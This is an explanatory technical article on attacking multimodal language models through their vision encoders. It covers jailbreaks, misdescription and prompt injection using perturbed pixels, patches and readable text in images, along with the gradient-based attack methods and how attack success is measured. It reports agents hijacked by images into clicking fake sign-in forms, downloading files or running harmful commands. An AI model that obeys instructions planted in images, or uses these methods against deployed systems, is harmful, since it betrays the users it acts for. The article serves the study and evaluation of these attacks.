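# Vision Encoders as a Route for Attacks on Multimodal Language Models

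## How an image reaches a language model and where refusal is learned

A multimodal model is a language model that accepts images as well as text. People use such models to describe photographs, read charts and scanned documents, and answer questions about what is on a screen. A language model computes only with vectors (ordered lists of numbers), so an image has to become a set of vectors first. In most current designs, a separate network called the vision encoder converts it.

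Anyone who can alter the picture can alter those vectors. Researchers have done this to make models describe things that are not in the picture, and to jailbreak them, which means getting them to comply with requests that their safety training should make them refuse. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) tabulates 65 works on attacks and their causes, 58 of which involve images or video.

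### From pixels to vectors

The usual test case is LLaVA, a family of open models first released in 2023 with a very simple design. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduces the second version, LLaVA-1.5, which uses a small network called the projector to connect the image half of CLIP (an OpenAI model trained to match pictures with captions) to an open language model called Vicuna.

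Suppose a user uploads a photograph. The software resizes it to 336 by 336 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 338,688 numbers. The encoder cuts the picture into 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, with 24 along each side. A first layer turns the 588 numbers in each patch into a vector of 1,024 numbers. These vectors then pass through 24 more layers. In every layer, each patch's vector takes in information from all the others through an operation called attention. A vector that starts as a record of some grey pixels can therefore end up encoding that they belong to an elephant's ear.

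The encoder's output is a table of 576 rows and 1,024 columns. The language model cannot use it yet, because its own word vectors have a different length and a different arrangement. In the first LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) presented in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, the projector was a single matrix:

$$H = W \cdot Z, \qquad Z = E(x)$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $E$ is the encoder, $Z$ is the encoder's output, $W$ is the projector's matrix, and $H$ is the projector's output, whose vectors have the same length as word vectors. LLaVA-1.5 replaces the single matrix with two layers. *X-LLaVA* (2024), a paper on a bilingual variant, gives the final output as 576 vectors of 5,120 numbers each.

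Text takes a shorter path. The software splits a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector in a fixed table. The language model then processes the image and text vectors as one sequence, using the same layers. A twenty-token question adds 20 vectors to the picture's 576, so the picture can make up most of the input.

Later models vary the details. Qwen3-VL's projector merges each two-by-two block of patch vectors into one, and the model also feeds vectors from several encoder layers into the matching layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). A few recent models have no separate encoder.

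How the parts were trained to work together matters for security. Liu and colleagues first trained only the matrix $W$, on 595,000 pictures with captions, until the language model could produce the caption from the projected vectors. They then trained $W$ and the language model together on 158,000 examples of questions and answers about pictures. They kept the encoder frozen in both stages, so the encoder in the first LLaVA has exactly the same weights as the one anybody can download from OpenAI.

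### What CLIP and SigLIP learn

An embedding is the vector or set of vectors that an encoder produces for an input. CLIP's embeddings were learned before any chat model was involved. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) gathered 400 million pictures with their accompanying text from the internet and trained two networks together, one for pictures and one for text. At each training step, the networks are trained to identify the real pairs in a batch of $N$ pictures and their $N$ captions, which can be paired in $N \times N$ ways. With their batch size of 32,768, each step has more than a billion wrong pairings.

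The measure of a match is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\|a\|\,\|b\|}$$

It equals 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposed. Their lengths make no difference. The contrastive loss, the quantity that training drives down, is

$$L_{\text{CLIP}} = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_j}}+\log\frac{e^{t\,u_i\cdot v_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{t\,u_j\cdot v_i}}\right)$$

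where $u_i$ is the embedding of picture $i$ and $v_i$ that of its caption, both scaled to length 1 so that $u_i \cdot v_i$ is their cosine similarity. The index $j$ runs over the whole batch, and $t$ is a positive scale that the model learns. The first fraction is the share that the right caption gets when all captions in the batch compete for picture $i$. The second is the same contest with the pictures competing for caption $i$. Radford and colleagues started $t$ at about 14 and capped it at 100. At the cap, a caption whose cosine similarity is higher by only 0.05 gets about 148 times the weight, so small differences in angle carry a good deal of information.

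SigLIP, a later design from Google, drops the contest. Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, treat every pairing as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$L_{\text{SigLIP}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_{ij}(t\,u_i\cdot v_j+b)}}$$

The label $z_{ij}$ is 1 for a real pair and −1 for any other, and $b$ is a learned offset. The offset starts at −10, which gives an unrelated pair a starting probability of less than one in 20,000 of being real, a sensible first guess when nearly all pairings are wrong. No term depends on the rest of the batch, which saves memory. Zhai and colleagues found the new loss clearly better for batches below about 16,000 pairs, but the gap closed as batches grew.

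Neither formula has a term that keeps an embedding stable when the pixels change slightly. Both reward correct matching on the training pictures, and apart from resizing, Radford and colleagues altered those pictures only by random cropping. Adversarial training is meant to add this stability by using deliberately perturbed pictures. CLIP's loss also compares a single vector for the whole picture, so it only indirectly shaped the patch vectors that LLaVA takes from near the end of the encoder.

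A network's activations are the numbers it computes between its input and its output. A feature is a direction in those activations that responds to some property of the input, such as stripes, a face or printed text. The dot product of the activations with that direction measures how strongly the feature is present. A single embedding carries many features, and an attacker who pushes it along one of these directions can make later layers compute as if the corresponding property were present.

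### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

A gradient is a list of slopes, one per input number, that gives how much some score would change if that number rose a little. Anyone who holds a network's weights can compute all 338,688 slopes for a picture together, at a cost of the same order as running the network once. For a small change $\delta$ to the picture, with $\delta_k$ the change to value $k$ and $g_k$ its slope, the score $s$ moves by roughly

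$$s(x+\delta) - s(x) \approx \sum_k g_k\,\delta_k$$

If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, the largest rise this sum allows is $\varepsilon \sum_k |g_k|$, reached when each value changes by the full $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its slope. Each contribution is tiny, but there are hundreds of thousands of them and they all add to the rise. Random noise of the same size has much less effect because its contributions mostly cancel. The approximation holds only close to the starting point, so in practice an attack takes many short steps and recomputes the slopes after each one.

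Text does not allow this, because each token is an entry in a fixed list and there is nothing halfway between "cat" and "car". The list for Google's Gemma 4 models has 262,000 entries, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). A gradient can be computed for a word's vector, but a step along it leads to a point that belongs to no word. An attacker limited to text can use the gradient as a hint about which token to swap, but must then test the swap. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, describe the continuous space of images as far more open to manipulation than the discrete space of tokens. Image vectors also need not match any word's vector, so an image can give the language model inputs that no typed sentence could produce.

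An adversarial perturbation is a pixel change $\delta$ that someone has computed in order to alter a model's behaviour. Its usual size limit, the perturbation budget, is

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$$

Malik and colleagues, like many others, test at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value. Researchers write this limit as a fraction because networks usually receive pixel values rescaled to run from 0 to 1. On the original scale of 0 to 255, a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A change of eight steps is about 3 per cent of the full range and is hard to see on an ordinary photograph. Other limits exist, such as one on how many pixels may change.

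For a multimodal model the score usually comes from the model's own training loss, which Malik and colleagues write as

$$\mathcal{L}(x, p, y) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x,\, p)$$

with $p$ the user's text, $y$ an answer of $T$ tokens, $y_t$ its token number $t$ and $y_{<t}$ the tokens before it. The loss is low when the model finds the answer likely. An untargeted attack looks for the $\delta$ within the budget that makes the correct answer as unlikely as possible. A targeted attack makes an answer of the attacker's choosing as likely as possible, and that answer may be one the model would normally refuse to give.

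### How models learn to refuse

After its first training stage, a language model can predict the next token of text from the web and similar sources, but it does not consistently refuse harmful requests. To teach refusal, developers collect requests that the model should decline, pair them with suitable refusals, and train the model to give those refusals a high probability. Many then add preference training, in which people, or another model working from written rules, compare two candidate answers to the same request. A second network learns to predict these choices, and developers train the language model to produce answers that this network scores highly.

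Refusal training gives the model a tendency to refuse, stored in the same weights as its other abilities. Some products put separate filters around the model, but no component inside it checks requests against a list. The opening words of a refusal become likely when the input resembles the requests in the training set, but training does not guarantee a refusal when the input is unlike them.

LLaVA learned to refuse almost entirely from text. Vicuna learned whatever refusals it has before it was joined to an encoder. The 158,000 picture examples that Liu and colleagues added consist of 58,000 conversations, 23,000 detailed descriptions and 77,000 reasoning questions, all about everyday photographs, and none of these categories is for refusals. A text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the answers from captions and object positions. LLaVA-1.5 added data on visual questions, reading text in images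 and locating objects, along with ShareGPT, a collection of users' chats with ChatGPT. The ShareGPT chats probably include some refusals, but they are also text. So in nearly every example that contained a picture, the right response was to answer, and the model may well have learned to answer whenever it is given a picture.

Some refusal learned on text may still carry over to images, because the first training stage makes projected image vectors function like words. Liu and colleagues compare this stage to training a "visual tokenizer" for the language model. If a photograph of a weapon produces the same activations as the word for it, a refusal learned on the word should also apply to the photograph. This argument is plausible for ordinary photographs but weaker for a perturbed picture, whose vectors an attacker has chosen to produce different activations.

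Developers today do more than LLaVA's did, but it is hard for outsiders to tell how much more. Google DeepMind's policies for Gemma 4 cover child sexual abuse material, dangerous instructions, sexually explicit content, hate speech and harassment. The *Gemma 4 Technical Report*'s passage on training mentions "train-time mitigations" for these policies but does not give the number of training examples that contained images.

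### A few encoders in many models

Training an encoder takes a lot of compute. SigLIP 2 processed 40 billion examples of pictures with text during training, according to *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). Comparing finished encoders also takes a lot, because each one needs its own training run with a language model. *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) needed 210 multimodal models to compare 70 encoders. Most developers of open models therefore use a public encoder that has already performed well.

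The vision encoder is very often a SigLIP. Qwen3-VL started from the official SigLIP 2 weights and trained them further. *VideoLLaMA 3* (2025) compared CLIP, SigLIP and a third encoder and kept SigLIP, which did best on tasks that involve reading fine text. *Firebolt-VL* (2026) also uses SigLIP. *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (2026) chose a SigLIP 2 of about 400 million parameters for its experiments as representative of recent advanced models.

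A weakness in one of these encoders can therefore appear in many products, and an attacker can study it for as long as they like on a downloaded copy. Further training, as in Qwen3-VL, changes the weights, so researchers have to measure how much of the weakness remains.

The habit of reusing existing encoders may be weakening. Brown and colleagues trained encoders from scratch together with the language model and found that they performed about as well as encoders pretrained on the same data. Moonshot AI has done the same with Kimi K3. Its encoder, MoonViT-V2, has 401 million parameters, according to the *Kimi K3* model card. It was trained from random weights, whereas the earlier MoonViT started from SigLIP, according to the *MoonViT V2* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes an encoder trained contrastively on about 300 million pairs, much as Radford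 and colleagues trained CLIP. These new encoders do not share SigLIP's exact weights, but Moonshot AI has released all of Kimi K3's weights, so an attacker can compute gradients through its encoder just as easily.

Developers of the strongest closed models publish little about how their systems take in images. The Gemma team reprinted a June 2026 ranking that gives the architecture and parameter counts of the open models but has only dashes for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which ranks first. An outsider who wants to know whether such a model shares an encoder with an open one can only prepare images on the open model and test them on the closed one.

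## Choosing the attacker, the harm and the measure of success

Testers usually summarise an attack's results as one number, the share of cases in which it worked. The same picture can score 100 per cent in one test and 0 in another because the testers assumed different attackers or counted different things as success.

### Access and supply

A threat model is a set of assumptions about an attacker, the most important of which is the attacker's access. In a white-box attack, the attacker has all the weights and can therefore compute gradients. Anyone who downloads LLaVA or Qwen3-VL has this access. Some attackers have only the vision encoder, for example when a company has connected a public SigLIP encoder to a private language model. They can steer the embedding but cannot compute how the language model will respond to it. Jain and colleagues call this kind of partial access grey-box.

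A black-box attacker has no access to the target's weights. The attacker can prepare the picture on a surrogate, an open model that stands in for the target, and hope that the attack transfers. The attacker can also send pictures to the target, read its answers and adjust, but this gives the provider a chance to notice. Jain and colleagues tabulate 36 black-box works, 16 white-box, four grey-box and nine that mix these settings. White-box tests show the worst case, which is realistic for an open model but is weak evidence of what outsiders can do to a closed one.

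Attacks also differ in who supplies the picture. A user who wants a forbidden answer can upload any picture, write the accompanying text and try again after each refusal. A third party controls much less. Third parties usually target agents, which are models that act for a user by clicking, typing or calling other software. An agent may encounter a stranger's picture in an advertisement, a product listing or a social media post. *MIRAGE* (2026), a study of agents that browse the web, assumes the attacker is a dishonest merchant or advertiser who does not know exactly what the user will ask for or what else will be on the screen.

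### Three goals

Most attacks on a deployed model have one of three goals. A misdescription attack makes the model describe a picture falsely. A jailbreak makes it comply with a request it should refuse. Planted instructions, also known as prompt injection, make it carry out a task chosen by whoever made the picture instead of what the user asked for.

An attack can succeed at one kind of harm without succeeding at another. A model that answers a forbidden request written in a picture has been jailbroken, even though it read the picture correctly. A model that describes a perturbed photograph of a dog as a photograph of a bus has made an error without breaking any rule. When an agent clicks "Continue" on a fake sign-in notice, it takes an action that refusal training normally doesn't cover.

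Chen, Tsai and colleagues (2026), in *Repeat-After-Me*, point out a further difference, which is that the user in a jailbreak already wants the harmful result, whereas a planted instruction has to compete with the user's own request. They tested three attacks on six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, using perturbations computed on surrogate models. The user asked an ordinary question about a document, and the perturbed image was meant to make the model leak personal data or issue one exact command to another program. Two of the attacks never worked, and the third worked in at most 10 per cent of cases on any model.

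Yet Dong and colleagues (2023), whose work Jain and colleagues describe, used surrogate encoders to reliably make Google's Bard misdescribe pictures. Bard was an older system, which may explain part of the difference in results. Causing a misdescription is also easier than producing a working command, because almost any wrong description counts as success, while a command with one misspelt argument does nothing.

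### Four kinds of picture

A bounded perturbation changes each pixel by no more than a set limit. A visible patch can change pixels by any amount, but only within a small area, and an attacker can often reuse it on other pictures. A typographic attack puts readable words in the picture. A meaningful scene causes harm through what it shows and how that combines with the question. Jain and colleagues cite Miao and colleagues (2025), who used images to build realistic harmful contexts around a request.

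Attackers usually need gradients from some model to compute a perturbation or a patch. They can attack with written words or scenes in an image without gradients, as long as the target model reads and interprets pictures well. Making an encoder less sensitive to small pixel changes will therefore probably not stop these attacks.

Four cases show how these choices combine. The first is Dong and colleagues' attack on Bard. Shayegani and colleagues (2023) used only a vision encoder to compute pictures that, when paired with generic text, led models to give harmful answers. Gong and colleagues put harmful requests in pictures as readable words. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) perturbed part of a computer screen to take over an agent that works from screenshots.

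| Case | Access | Supplier | Goal | Kind of picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | Surrogate encoders | User or third party | Misdescription | Bounded perturbation |
| Shayegani and colleagues | Encoder only | User | Jailbreak | Computed perturbation |
| Gong and colleagues | Queries only | User | Jailbreak | Readable text |
| Aichberger and colleagues | Full weights | Third party | Planted instruction | Bounded perturbation in one region |

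### One attempt or many

The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack reaches its goal:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} J(r_i, q_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is the request or goal in case $i$, $r_i$ is the model's answer, and $J$ is a judge that returns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, note that $n$ counts goals, not attempts. Models usually pick their words partly at random, so a tester can draw one answer per goal or draw $K$ answers and count a success if any of them qualifies. If a single attempt works with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, best-of-$K$ scoring gives

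$$P(\text{at least one success}) = 1-(1-p)^K$$

When $p$ is 1 per cent, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent attempts is 98 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues took the number 392 from a published comparison of two text jailbreaks. One scored 89 per cent using the best of 392 answers, and the other scored 31 per cent using a single answer.

The best-of-$K$ success rate also depends on how the chance of success varies across requests. Suppose an attack has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding on every request against one model, but against another it always succeeds on a fifth of the requests and never on the rest. With one attempt per request, the success rate is 20 per cent for both models. With ten independent attempts, it rises to 89 per cent for the first model and stays at 20 per cent for the second.

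Repeated attempts can account for much of the success that testers credit to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 supposedly harmful requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each, without a jailbreak, and at least one of the 50 responses was judged a success for 83 per cent of the requests. An earlier study had reported success rates of 31 per cent for one attempt at the same requests and 88 per cent for the best jailbreak it tried. The two studies' judges were not identical, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Some of the requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps.

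Best-of-$K$ is a suitable measure when the attacker is a user who can keep trying. When the attacker is a third party whose picture an agent processes only once, the single-attempt rate is a better guide to one user's risk. That rate can still understate the total harm, because one picture may reach many people. Aichberger and colleagues calculate that if agents had hundreds of millions of users, a success rate of one in a million would compromise hundreds of computers.

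### Judges and confused answers

Kao, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Great Contradiction Showdown*, list the three usual kinds of judge: a search for stock refusal phrases such as "I am sorry", review by a language model, and review by people. The phrase search is quick but misses refusals phrased differently, and human review is slow.

*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) compares eight automatic judges on the same 1,040 answers from two Llama models under a text jailbreak. One of the researchers labelled the answers by hand and found 48 successes, a rate of 4.2 per cent for one model and 5.0 per cent for the other. The judges' rates for a single model ranged from 1.9 to 7.7 per cent. OpenAI's moderation filter counted 58 successes, close to the researcher's total, but only 13 of them were among the researcher's 48. For the newer model, it flagged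 34 answers that the researcher had not counted, and 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The success rate also depends on the cutoff. For one judge that scored answers from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6 per cent if a 3 was enough and 1.3 per cent if only a 5 counted.

A judge's errors can also create a difference between two models that are equally safe. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

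$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where $\alpha$ is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR is the share of failures that it mistakes for successes. Suppose that $\alpha$ is 50 per cent for two models and the judge is right 80 per cent of the time on both. If TPR and FPR are 76 and 16 per cent on one model, its measured rate is 46 per cent. If they are 90 and 30 per cent on the other, its rate is 60 per cent.

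Confused answers are a particular problem for image attacks, because a perturbed picture may make a model ramble or talk about something else. A phrase search counts such an answer as a jailbreak because it contains no apology. Wan and colleagues show the same error in a case where a model asked for fake news wrote a joke headline about a pizza-powered Tesla and added that it was false. Chouldechova and colleagues mention a judge that counted answers consisting only of control tokens as jailbreaks.

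Testers can also mistake a confused model for a safe one. Chen and colleagues count a command only if its name and arguments are exactly right and it is in the model's own command format. The attack therefore counts as a failure if the model says it will run the command or writes it as ordinary code, even though the model may have accepted the planted instruction. This rule is reasonable for measuring immediate damage, but it can overstate how well the model resists attacks. Testers can avoid both errors by recording refusals, normal answers, confused answers and compliance separately.

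### Scoring a wrong description

To measure misdescription, many researchers compare the model's caption with captions that people wrote for the same picture. The standard score is CIDEr, introduced in *CIDEr* (2014). It reduces words to their stems, so that "running" and "runs" match, and then lists every sequence of one to four words, as *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024) explains. Each sequence gets a weight that rises with its frequency in the caption and falls with the number of pictures whose human captions contain it. A word found in the captions of every picture gets a weight of zero, and a common word like "a" counts for much less than "giraffe".

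For sequences of length $n$, the weights of a caption form a vector $g_n$. The score is the average cosine similarity between the vector of the model's caption $c$ and those of the $m$ human captions $s_1, \dots, s_m$, added up over the four lengths with weights $w_n$:

$$\text{CIDEr}(c) = \sum_{n=1}^{4} w_n \cdot \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\frac{g_n(c)\cdot g_n(s_j)}{\|g_n(c)\|\,\|g_n(s_j)\|}$$

The evaluation server in *Microsoft COCO Captions* (2015) uses a variant, CIDEr-D, which limits the credit for repeated words and penalises differences in length to stop captions from scoring well by repeating likely words. Published scores can exceed 100 because they are not percentages. In tests by Malik and colleagues, LLaVA-1.5's caption score fell from 100.3 on clean pictures to 9.6 with a perturbation budget of 4/255 and 5.1 with 8/255.

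A fall of this size shows that the captions no longer match the pictures. But CIDEr only compares words, so a refusal, nonsense and a fluent description of another scene can all score near zero. An attacker who wants one particular false description needs a test that checks whether that description appeared.

### Pictures that take over agents

Aichberger and colleagues tested agents that control a Windows computer from screenshots. The researchers had the full weights of the agents' Llama 3.2 vision models, but could perturb only about one-seventh of the screen, either in the desktop background or in a social media post. They tried to make the agents output a short program that would exhaust the computer's memory or open a pornographic website. They sampled five answers per case at each randomness setting and reported the average success rate, counting an answer only if it matched the intended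 program exactly.

Patches prepared for one request and one screen always worked on that pair. They worked 31 to 100 per cent of the time with new requests, but never on new screens. Patches prepared on 12 requests and 12 screens also worked on new combinations of requests and screens. They worked every time when the model always chose its most likely next token, and 75 to 90 per cent of the time with ordinary random sampling. A patch prepared on three Llama models worked on all three but failed on a fourth. These are strong results for an attacker who knows which model the agent runs on.

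Web pages are harder to predict because products move around and the agent's software passes on only part of what the model writes. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attack as successful only when the browser clicked the attacker's item. They kept only tasks in which the agent chose a different item when the picture was unaltered. By this measure, the best earlier attack succeeded 17.4 per cent of the time. Their own attack, which perturbs one product or profile picture within a limit of 16/255, averaged 91.9 per cent on the same agents, so the earlier low rates did not show that the agents were robust. The 91.9 per cent comes from page layouts also used to prepare the attack, and the agents ran on fairly small open models.

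Readable text works better than perturbations against closed models. In Chen and colleagues' tests, text in the image produced the exact harmful command in 47 per cent of cases on both GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and in 85 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are in effect best-of-$K$ figures, because the search could try up to 1,600 versions for each goal. A single unrefined version worked in only 6 per cent of cases on GPT-5.5 and 4 per cent on Claude.

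Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, split success into three levels: diversion, when the agent reaches the attacker's page; engagement, when it tries to interact with that page; and compromise, when it completes the harmful act, such as typing into a fake sign-in form or downloading a file. Without a defence, their pop-ups, which looked like ordinary notices, compromised about 90 per cent of runs on agents built on Qwen3-VL-8B. With one detector switched on, the agent that uses only screenshots had a diversion rate of 77 per cent, an engagement rate of 0 and a compromise rate of 24 per cent. All of these compromises were direct downloads, which need no second page and so are not counted in the other two rates.

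Another model, Muse-Glimmer-30B, had a compromise rate of 33 per cent on a pop-up offering a browser extension, against 68 per cent for Google's Gemma 4. Muse's lower rate mostly reflects poor control of the browser. It usually pressed a key when it needed to click the button, and did so as its first action in 65 of 87 runs on the original pop-ups with no defence. A version that clicked more accurately might be easier to compromise.

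## Measuring how far a small perturbation moves the encoder's output

A tester who has an encoder's weights can measure its sensitivity to small perturbations without running a language model. The tester perturbs a picture within the budget, encodes the original and altered versions, and measures the distance between the two output vectors. The result applies to every multimodal model that uses the same encoder weights. But the distance doesn't show whether a model's answers change, so researchers usually also run a full model on the altered picture.

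### Pushing away and pulling towards

Attacks on the encoder alone have one of two objectives. Let $E(x)$ be the encoder's output for picture $x$, and let $D$ be a measure of distance, such as one minus the cosine similarity or the mean squared difference. An attacker can push the embedding away from its clean value,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x)\big)$$

or pull it towards that of a chosen picture $x'$,

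$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} D\big(E(x+\delta),\, E(x')\big)$$

Pushing moves the embedding away from its original value without specifying what it should become. Pulling tries to make the encoder give a perturbed photograph of, for example, a tank nearly the same vectors as a photograph of an ambulance. Neither formula includes a question, an answer or a language model.

The usual way to solve both problems is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write one step of it as

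$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^t)\big)\Big)$$

Here $L$ is the quantity the attacker wants to raise, which is the distance for a push and minus the distance for a pull. The attacker computes the slope of $L$ for every pixel value and moves each value by a small amount $\alpha$, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative. If a value has then moved more than $\varepsilon$ from the original, the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ returns it to the edge of the budget. The attacker recomputes the slopes and repeats these steps. A push has to begin from a slightly altered picture, because the distance and all its slopes are zero at the original.

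The method can stop at a perturbation that is stronger than similar ones but not the strongest possible, so a failed attack does not prove that an encoder is safe. Mądry and colleagues tested how much this matters by running the method from 100,000 random starting points for each of several pictures. The final losses were close together, with no extreme outliers, which suggests that other gradient-based methods would not find much more harmful perturbations. However, the networks they tested were classifiers for handwritten digits and very small photographs, not large encoders.

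### A worked example with one feature

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a linear model to show how tiny pixel changes add up.

Suppose a feature is a weighted sum of the pixel values of a picture 224 pixels wide and 224 high. With three colours, the picture has 150,528 values. Let every weight have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the budget be 8/255, or about 0.031. An aligned perturbation raises each value that has a positive weight by the full budget and lowers each value that has a negative weight by the same amount. The feature then rises by

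$$\varepsilon\sum_k |w_k| = \frac{8}{255}\times 0.001\times 150{,}528 \approx 4.7$$

Now replace the aligned perturbation with random noise, drawn evenly between $-8/255$ and $8/255$ for each value. The contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift, measured by the standard deviation, is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{3}}\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2} = \frac{8/255}{\sqrt 3}\times 0.001\times\sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 0.007$$

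The aligned perturbation therefore has 672 times the effect of noise with the same maximum size. When all weights have the same size, this ratio is $\sqrt{3n}$ for $n$ inputs. For a square colour picture, that equals three times the width in pixels, so the ratio would be 1,008 at LLaVA-1.5's width of 336 pixels.

A shift of 4.7 is also large compared with how much the feature varies between images. If every pixel value were drawn at random between 0 and 1, the feature's standard deviation across images would be only about 0.11. Photographs are not random pixels, so a real feature could vary more or less than this.

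### What the example leaves out

Unlike a weighted sum, a real encoder has slopes that change as the picture changes, and each layer rescales the vectors it receives. Mądry and colleagues found that the larger the perturbation, the less it resembled the gradient at the original picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are less linear along the gradient-sign direction than along random ones, and treats this as evidence against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation. Small aligned changes can still add up in a network that is only roughly linear over short distances, but the weighted-sum example cannot predict how far a particular encoder's output will move.

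The example also has only one feature, while LLaVA-1.5's encoder produces 589,824 numbers per picture, and one perturbation cannot align with the weights of all of them. Pixel values near 0 or 255 also have less room to change.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, measured the effect of noise on the real CLIP encoder. They added random noise $n$ to pictures and recorded how far the embedding moved relative to its length:

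$$\tau = \frac{\|E(x+n)-E(x)\|}{\|E(x)\|}$$

The threshold of 0.2, chosen using clean pictures, separates normal from unusually stable pictures under noise of up to 4/255. This suggests that such noise commonly moves a clean picture's embedding by at least a fifth of its length. Yet the noise hardly affected CLIP's average accuracy at classifying pictures across 16 datasets, which was 61.5 per cent without it and 61.6 per cent with it. A computed perturbation of only 1/255, designed to make CLIP misclassify pictures, cut the average to 3.5 per cent. The distance an embedding moves is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the tester also checks how the move affects the output.

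### Which vectors the language model reads

CLIP's encoder adds an extra vector, called the class token, to the patch vectors, or patch tokens. The class token collects information about the whole picture. CLIP compares it with captions, and early encoder-only attacks moved it. LLaVA discards it and passes only the patch tokens to the projector. An attack can therefore move the class token a long way even though the language model never receives it.

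*VEAttack* (Mei, Wang et al., 2025) attacks the patch tokens instead. On clean images from COCO, a standard set of everyday photographs, LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions have a CIDEr score of 115.5. With a budget of 2/255, attacking the class token lowered the score to 43.6, while attacking the patch tokens lowered it to 10.8. Attacking both lowered it only to 22.0, so including the class token used part of the budget with little benefit.

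The choice of distance mattered about as much. In the same setting, a perturbation based on cosine similarity lowered the score to 10.8, while one based on Euclidean distance lowered it only to 46.9. A tester who tried only Euclidean distance would have thought the encoder much more robust than it is.

The altered vectors still have to pass through the projector. For a projector that is a single matrix $W$, Mei and colleagues prove that

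$$\|\Delta H\| \ge \sigma_{\min}(W)\,\|\Delta Z\|$$

where $\Delta Z$ is the change in the encoder's output, $\Delta H$ is the change in what the language model receives, and $\sigma_{\min}(W)$ is the smallest factor by which the matrix stretches any direction. They measured this factor as about 0.6 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which means that no change could disappear completely. That model's projector has two layers with a non-linear step between them, however, so the proof does not strictly cover it.

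*Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026), a study of models that control robots, gives a reason to attack the vectors after the projector. The projector can weaken some directions more than others, so an attack on the encoder's raw output may waste effort on the weakened ones. The bound allows this because it only limits how much any direction can shrink. Someone who has the projector's weights can therefore get a more relevant measurement, with little extra work, by measuring the change after the projector.

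### How much the model's answers change

Mei and colleagues tested VEAttack on two sizes of LLaVA-1.5 and on OpenFlamingo-9B, an open model that reads image vectors through extra attention layers. All three models use CLIP. On 500 images per task, a perturbation budget of 4/255 reduced the average COCO caption score from 104.8 to 5.8, and even a budget of 2/255 reduced it to 9.8.

Performance fell less on questions about pictures. At 4/255, average accuracy on TextVQA, where the answer usually depends on words in the picture, fell from 33.3 to 8.1 per cent, the 75.7 per cent relative drop that the paper's abstract gives for question answering. On VQAv2, a broader set of questions, accuracy fell from 66.2 to 36.3 per cent, a relative drop of 45.2 per cent. The average score on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell if a named object is present, fell from 78.1 to 49.0.

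Mei and colleagues suggest that the language model pays more attention to the user's words when answering a question than when writing a caption. They found that average attention to the image tokens was slightly lower on VQAv2 than on captions, 0.08 against 0.10. But more of the difference may come from the questions themselves. Many VQAv2 questions have a yes-or-no answer or an obvious likely one, so a model can answer some of them correctly without the image.

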